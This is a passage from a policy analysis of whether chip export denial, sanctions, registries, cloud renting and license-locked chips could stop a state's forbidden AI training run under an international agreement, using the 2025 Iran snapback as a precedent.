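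In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that today's technology could let an agreement keep new chips from a violator. Like the draft agreement, their scheme would track new chips and refuse transfers to outsiders. The supply chain has so few factories that governments could halt production as a last resort. But the paper covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty. Those obstacles account for much of the delay in the US chip controls.

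Smuggling is another reason for caution, because it means a ban would not guarantee that deliveries fell to zero. If nearly all of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate for China arrived in the 26 months after the H800 ban, smugglers brought in about 25,000 a month, the same rate as in the table. However, a smaller country would lack China's trading networks and money, and an agreement that tracked each chip should be harder to cheat than a US control.

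### The break-even

The number of chips at which the violator and denial finish together is:

chips = total FLOP / ((detection delay + lag) × peak speed × utilization)

With one month to detect and a 24-month lag, the violator has 25 months, or 65.7 million seconds. For a run of 5×10^26 FLOP:

5×10^26 / (65.7 million × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 19,000 H100s

A violator with more chips than that finishes first, even if denial then stopped everything at once. The break-even rises when denial is faster and when the forbidden run is larger:

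| Lag | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP | 2.5×10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48,000 | 238,000 | 1.2 million |
| 3 months | 24,000 | 119,000 | 590,000 |
| 6 months | 14,000 | 68,000 | 340,000 |
| 12 months | 7,300 | 37,000 | 183,000 |
| 24 months | 3,800 | 19,000 | 95,000 |

The other assumptions also move the 19,000 figure:

- At 20 percent utilization it doubles to 38,000.
- If the violator spends its first three months installing chips, it rises to about 22,000.
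- If detection takes six months, it falls to about 16,000.
- If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three, it falls to about 6,300.

Denial would act too late against the largest holders even if the lag and utilization were favorable to it. With a 12-month lag and 20 percent utilization, the break-even is about 73,000 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger and Alibaba's at Zhangbei are already larger.

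Nineteen thousand chips is also less than 0.1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI. They calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions of these chips have no known owner. But they judge that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a single site at the 19,000 break-even should be visible.

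That makes declaration at the start of an agreement especially valuable. As an alternative to declaring everything at once, Scher and colleagues suggest that states declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. If the declarations were honest, all single sites above the break-even would be under inspection within 40 days.

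### Agreements with a clock

The time available for a response may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if two countries pause AI development and the follower, whose AI is six months behind the leader's, secretly starts again. During the pause, both countries stop trying to build more capable AI but continue safety research.

The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. While the leader stands still, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows as it approaches. In the simplest version of the model, it catches up after:

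T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. A 12-month catch-up time after a six-month lead implies a u of about 3.9, so the follower initially makes about 80 percent of its progress by learning from the leader.

The leader keeps its lead only if its detection and implementation delays total less than this catch-up time, or if the pause was due to end sooner. In Gan's full model, both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. Research has diminishing returns, so the pace of research at a given level of capability doubles only every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap at the start is the same.

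Gan's response is for the leader to restart its own development. The last two columns below replace the restart with denial and assume, very favorably to denial, that it stops the follower completely when the lag ends. All three responses start after one month of detection.

| Cheating begins | Catch-up time | Restart within a month | Denial with a 6-month lag | Denial with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
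| At the start | 12 months | In time | In time | Too late |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months | In time | In time | Too late |
| After 18 months | 7.10 months | In time | Barely in time | Too late |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months | In time | Too late | Too late |

A fixed standard fails for the same reason. Suppose the agreement requires the parties to detect cheating within a year, which is acceptable on the first day. If the follower starts cheating after 12 months and the others find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, an earlier end to the pause, or additional safeguards.

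Slow responses also make the agreement harder to sustain. Gan adds a game in which both countries pay for monitoring and stay in the agreement only while it costs them less than they gain. In the main example, deterring the follower requires about a 32 percent chance that it will be discovered in time. As the response window shrinks, reaching that chance requires more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. A one-month implementation delay brings that date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. Under the same condition, an agreement could not start if its only response took more than about five months to work.

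The precise dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose illustrative values for how much the countries care about survival and control, and says that no evidence guides them. Being overtaken for a while may not be decisive either, since in Gan's baseline a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still reaches the final stage of AI development first. The catch-up time could also be much shorter than 12 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up from the same six-month gap in only 4.4 months.

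Export controls and sanctions seem to work too slowly to stop a training run before it ends, and adding chips shortens the run further. If 100,000 H100s become 400,000 after a year, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes 36 days instead of 145.

Gan's model also suggests that denial would be more useful if it applied to both countries. The catch-up time falls only because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that kept new chips out of both countries would slow or stop that fall. Milder limits have a modest effect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, so protecting algorithms may be more useful than restricting hardware.

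### What denial can still do

The test is whether denial can stop a training run already in progress. A government may also decide not to start a run because it expects to lose trade for years afterward. Damage that comes after the run can still deter a violator who cares about it.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, relies heavily on this expectation. It argues that a state can expect to end up worse off if it breaks or stays outside an agreement backed by the main chip suppliers, because it would lose access to new chips while its old ones gradually wore out. Most countries with many advanced chips also depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so they have a lot to lose.

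How well the threat of denial works depends on what a state expects to gain from the forbidden model. It would probably not give up years of trade for a somewhat better chatbot. It might do so for a decisive military advantage, since it would expect to be too powerful to punish by the time the shortages arrived. Finke raises a similar doubt about reputation, which matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states that lack it.

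The MIRI team acknowledges the danger that a state will rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it. The team cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how to treat violators. But sanctions did not stop North Korea, and the team describes repeated sabotage in Iran's case, so neither example is strong evidence that trade restrictions alone deter a determined government.

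Threats of denial also have to be credible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks, and two months later its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing of some chips for China. A potential violator could reasonably expect to bargain its way out of a future ban.

Denial has a better chance of limiting what the violator does after the first run. The controls on China made it harder for its AI labs to serve users long before the controls delayed any major model. A violator with 100,000 H100s could immediately use its new model on the chips that trained it, but it could not easily offer the model to hundreds of millions of people or run vast numbers of copies.

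Denial would also slow the next run. If that run needs five times as many FLOP, a violator that can buy five times as many chips finishes in another 145 days, while one confined to its original 100,000 needs about two years. The delay begins as soon as the new chips fail to arrive, even if none of the old ones wear out. The extra 19 months may not help if the first model was already too dangerous, or could improve its successors without much more computing power.

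### How far the past cases carry over to an AI agreement

States and companies under restrictions save scarce supplies for the work they value most, and this is the part of the record that best applies to a training run. Russia protected its missile factories, and Huawei gave up its cheaper phones to save chips for more important products. A violator could protect a training run in the same way with much less effort, because the run uses almost no new supplies.

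The members of an AI agreement may be able to write rules faster than the United States did. The United States was often restraining an industry over a decade, while companies lobbied against it and allies had not agreed to help. Members would already have accepted the principle, could prepare the orders in advance, and would find a confirmed breach more alarming than a new Huawei phone. But even they may disagree about the evidence or fear the cost to their own companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to make shared export controls robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

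The historical cases may also understate what a broad coalition could do to a small violator. Russia could turn to China for chips and machine tools, and Chinese AI labs could rent American chips in Southeast Asia. The MIRI team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies were all members, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. A small state would then have no supplier comparable to China, although it could still use the hardware it already had.

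If China were the violator, denying it chips would be hard because it already has a stock of them, its own chip industry is growing, and the coalition would have lost a founding member. Denying chips to the United States would be harder still. Unlike any past target, it is home to the companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, and its technology and laws provide much of the leverage over chip supplies.

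## What would shorten the lag

Governments could cut the time it takes to issue rules from months to days by agreeing on penalties and drafting orders before anyone breaks the agreement. That would do little about chips the violator already has. A host can disconnect rented chips almost at once, but chips that stop working without a renewed license are probably five and a half to eight years away from wide use.

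### The 2025 snapback on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusually strong automatic penalty, known as "snapback". The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains. Russia and China can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback the United States, Britain or France could ensure that the old ones returned by vetoing that resolution.

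| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 August 2025 | France, Germany and Britain notify the Council |
| 11 | 8 September | South Korea, the Council's president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 12 | 9 September | Iran agrees with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to resume some cooperation |
| 22 | 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
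| 29 | 26 September | A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension fails by the same count |
| 30 | 27 September | Six earlier sanctions resolutions return at 8 p.m. New York time |
| 32 | 29 September | The European Union restores its own sanctions |

Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025) describes the last-minute vote, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025) gives the hour the sanctions returned.

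The legal step took as long as the deal's negotiators had planned. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the UK government's *Iran nuclear E3 letter 8 August 2025* (2025) counts more than 60 IAEA reports of breaches over six years. The three European governments opened the formal dispute process in January 2020. That stage should have lasted up to 35 days, and the sanctions would then have returned within about 65 days of the process opening. The parties extended the stage, and the sanctions returned more than five and a half years after the process opened. The Europeans may have acted in 2025 mainly because their right to restore the sanctions was about to expire in October.

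Snapback removed the need for a majority, but a government still had to decide to use it. An AI agreement could avoid some of the delay in deciding by tying the penalty to a clear event, such as a state shutting inspectors out of a data center for 48 hours.

### What the restored sanctions did

The economic effects of the snapback are much harder to find than its legal ones. Kozhanov (2026), in *Sanctions without shock?*, expected Iran to go on exporting 1.3 to 1.6 million barrels of oil a day, because most of it already reached China through covert channels. The discount Iran offered its buyers did widen in late 2025, from $3–6 a barrel to $8–10. Using the midpoints and 1.5 million barrels a day, the extra discount costs Iran:

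1.5 million × ($9 − $4.50) × 365 ≈ $2.5 billion a year

American sanctions also affect the discount, so the snapback's share is probably smaller.

Iranian oil exports reached a seven-year high of 2.3 million barrels a day in October 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Despite U.S. Sanctions, Iran's Oil Exports Hit Record Levels*. Middle East Forum's *Iran Increases Floating Oil Storage Amid Difficulty in Deliveries to China* objects that such figures count oil loaded onto tankers rather than oil delivered. The amount of Iranian oil stored at sea more than doubled between late August and early November, while Chinese ports unloaded less. That could be an early effect of the snapback of UN sanctions, but oil is an indirect test. The Stimson Center notes that these sanctions target the finance, shipping and insurance behind the oil trade, not oil exports themselves.

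Missile supplies are closer to what the sanctions were meant to stop. Bell and Mezzofiore's *Western intelligence says Iran is rearming despite UN sanctions, with China's help* cites European intelligence sources who said that shipments from China containing 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of missile fuel, began arriving on 29 September, two days after the sanctions returned. The chemical appears to fall outside the ban, according to Iran International's *Iran steps up imports of missile fuel precursor from China* (2025). The restored resolutions dated from 2006 to 2010, so bringing them back quickly also brought back any gaps in what they covered.

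Enforcement then stalled. The committee that oversees the sanctions did not meet in its first year (Arab News, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The UN secretary-general proposed a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the Council never approved its members (NDTV, *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia maintains, in a United Nations transcript, that the resolution containing the snapback expired in October 2025 and that the restored sanctions have no legal force.

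Only about five months of evidence are usable. The United States went to war with Iran around the end of February 2026, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). After that, nobody can separate the effects of sanctions from those of the war.

### Automatic penalties in an AI agreement

In the earlier stockpile example, a company that had ten months to buy extra parts ran short 33 months after the decision to deny. Under a snapback with a 30-day clock, it could buy only half a million extra parts and would run short after about 18 months.

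A thirty-day process would still be too slow to stop a training run, since 100,000 H100s can complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An AI agreement would need to stop deliveries on the first day and use the rest of the month to decide whether to resume them. A reversed veto would also prevent an accused state from blocking its own penalty, which it could do under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues because the Executive Council decides by consensus.

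The United States and China would both have reason to object, because each would be giving its rival the power to start a penalty on weak evidence. Penalties that return automatically can also be hard to lift, and a violator that doubts it will get relief has less reason to stop. When the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that UN relief would have to pass through a deeply divided Security Council.

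The penalty may also deprive the other parties of information. Iran said it would suspend its new arrangement with the IAEA, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). A state that similarly responded by expelling inspectors from its data centers would make its training run harder to monitor.

### Allied rules and ownership-based lists

The European Union followed the UN quickly because its governments had promised in October 2015 to restore their nuclear sanctions "without delay" if Iran seriously broke the deal. France, Germany and the EU's foreign policy chief asked for this one day after the August 2025 letter, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025). The decision came two days after the UN sanctions returned. Japan and the Netherlands had made no such promise about chipmaking machines, and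 Japan took nine months to follow the American controls of October 2022, while the Netherlands took 11.

The Council of the European Union then gave up some of that time by letting companies carry out many existing contracts until 1 January 2026, 126 days after the letter. The same concession to an AI violator's suppliers would cover most of a 145-day training run.

Rules drafted in advance can go out of date, too. A chip limit written in 2022 would have missed the H800. An order that bans all exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to one named country would avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to separate dangerous products from harmless ones. Exporters would object to losing the harmless trade. Allied governments would probably insist on deciding for themselves when the order applied, as the Dutch have over the MATCH Act. They could write such an order after a violation, but then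 they would be drafting and negotiating while the violator kept training AI models.

An ownership-based list, such as the suspended Affiliates Rule, covers a new subsidiary on the day the listed company founds it. But it would miss middlemen with no ownership link to the target, which probably include most of the small firms that import parts for Russian arms makers. Exporters dislike these lists because they have to trace the owners of every customer. Governments can adopt one after a violation, but by then the violator may already have middlemen in place.

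Location checks could help with the middlemen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to control AI chips, including one that times a chip's reply to a coded message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server that sent the message. By one estimate, a worldwide network would cost under $1 million over several years, and Ansari expects the software version to be ready soon. However, a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research. Exporters would also have to enroll the chips before smugglers got hold of them.

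### Limits on chip stocks

A limit on the number of chips in any one country would lengthen the violator's training run rather than shorten the lag. With a 24-month lag, the limit would have to be about 19,000 H100s, the break-even for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, so China would have to give up 99 percent of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory. If other measures cut the lag to three months, the limit could rise to 119,000, and China would have to give up 93 percent. The United States would have to give up at least as much, since OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million.

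These numbers support the objection that limits on chip stocks are the hardest part of an agreement to obtain. A government that accepts such limits does not yet know whether its rivals will comply, but it gives up its main means of leaving the agreement, and its companies lose chips they use to serve customers. Scher and colleagues concede that even their proposal, which lets countries keep their chips under inspection, would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States dropped even the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited only what other countries could buy. If the United States and China were willing to scrap nearly all their AI chips, the speed of sanctions would probably be a minor concern.

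A limit on holdings is more realistic for countries that have few chips to give up. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Governments could also limit purchases. In the stockpile example, the company would have run short after 26 months instead of 33 if sellers had refused to supply more than it normally used. Either limit has to be in place before the violation, because nobody can recall chips or parts that a hostile state already holds.

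### Registered and monitored sites

Monitoring lets a country keep its chips where others can watch them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all the chips in a facility are under control, the operator can cut their power from a single point. In principle, that reduces the lag to minutes.

A switch that cuts a site's power is hard to rely on because it is on the violator's territory. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency lost its access. A state that had decided to train a forbidden model could expel inspectors just as easily. The expulsion would at least warn the other parties, so monitored sites might reduce detection time from a month to a day or two even if nobody could cut the power.

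According to MIRI, inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. Finding all the chips would take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only about 15 percent. A registry would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations, which states would have to make before any violation. Companies would object that inspectors might learn their secrets, and armed forces would have even stronger reasons to refuse inspections.

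### Renting instead of selling

Cloud companies already suspend customers routinely, so Ansari rates cutting off rented chips as possible today. The remaining delay is the time it takes to notice the training run. Cloud companies should be able to notice it faster than foreign inspectors, since their billing records show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer could hide a large run by splitting it among several companies, so the companies would need to share their totals. The customer could also download a saved copy of the half-trained model and continue training elsewhere, unless the cloud company controlled what left the data center.

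US policy toward China moved in the opposite direction in 2026, easing sales of the H200 and restricting chip rentals. The rental rule limits what Chinese labs can do now, but a government that wants to be able to act suddenly in a later crisis would prefer that those labs rent chips in a country such as Malaysia rather than own them in China.

Renting computing power helps only if it replaces ownership before the violation. Many customers would object to depending on a foreign government that could disconnect them over an unrelated dispute, and some would worry about their data. China and the United States would be very unlikely to rent their most important computing power from each other. Renting is better suited to smaller countries, and it doesn't help when the host is the one breaking the agreement.

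### Chips with expiring licenses

A chip could be built to stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing its license. The authority signs each license with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting a new allowance of work. Every computation uses up part of the allowance, and the chip halts or slows down when none is left. In a scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, an expired chip falls to 1 percent of its normal speed.

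The circuits would be small. One design spreads thousands of independent checking blocks across the chip so that an attacker can't defeat the license by disabling one of them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up this share of an H100's 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

Like the snapback, an expiring license makes the penalty the default, so other governments would only have to withhold the next renewal. The table shows how much training 100,000 H100s could do at 40 percent utilization if their licenses had just been renewed when the other governments decided to stop renewing them. The last column adds a month of training before detection.

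| License length | FLOP after the decision | Total with one month undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5×10^24 | 1.1×10^26 |
| 7 days | 2.4×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |
| 30 days | 1.0×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 90 days | 3.1×10^26 | 4.2×10^26 |

Shortening the license from a week to a day saves little time if detection takes a month. It also means that a one-day failure at the licensing authority could stop every data center that follows the rules.

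Ansari considers sovereignty the main objection to switching off chips remotely. Whoever controls the license renewals would have leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each license. But if all of them had to sign, any one could shut down the others' chips, and if a majority were enough, a state could be outvoted. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

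### How soon licensed chips could matter

Off-switches for chips are not ready. Ansari classes them as needing further research because they are plausible but have no working prototype. Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fixed in the chip at manufacture and runs only approved basic software, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by license. But those protections were designed for ordinary commercial threats, and a state would have the chips in its own laboratories for years.

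Ansari argues that an agreement needs chips that reveal tampering, not ones that are impossible to tamper with, as in nuclear inspections. That may be enough for verification but not for shortening the lag, because a violator that had disabled a chip's lock could keep training after everyone knew about it.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

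Older chips would keep working in the meantime. Owners worldwide had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the fault rate Meta recorded, with no repairs, the number left would be:

20 million × e^(−0.091 × 5.5) ≈ 12 million after five and a half years

20 million × e^(−0.091 × 8) ≈ 10 million after eight years

A violator would need only a tiny part of that stock of unlocked chips. The parties to an agreement would have to find the chips and either put them under inspection or scrap them, which raises the same objections as limiting stocks. Chinese-made chips, about a third of China's computing power in 2026, would have locks only if China agreed to build them in.
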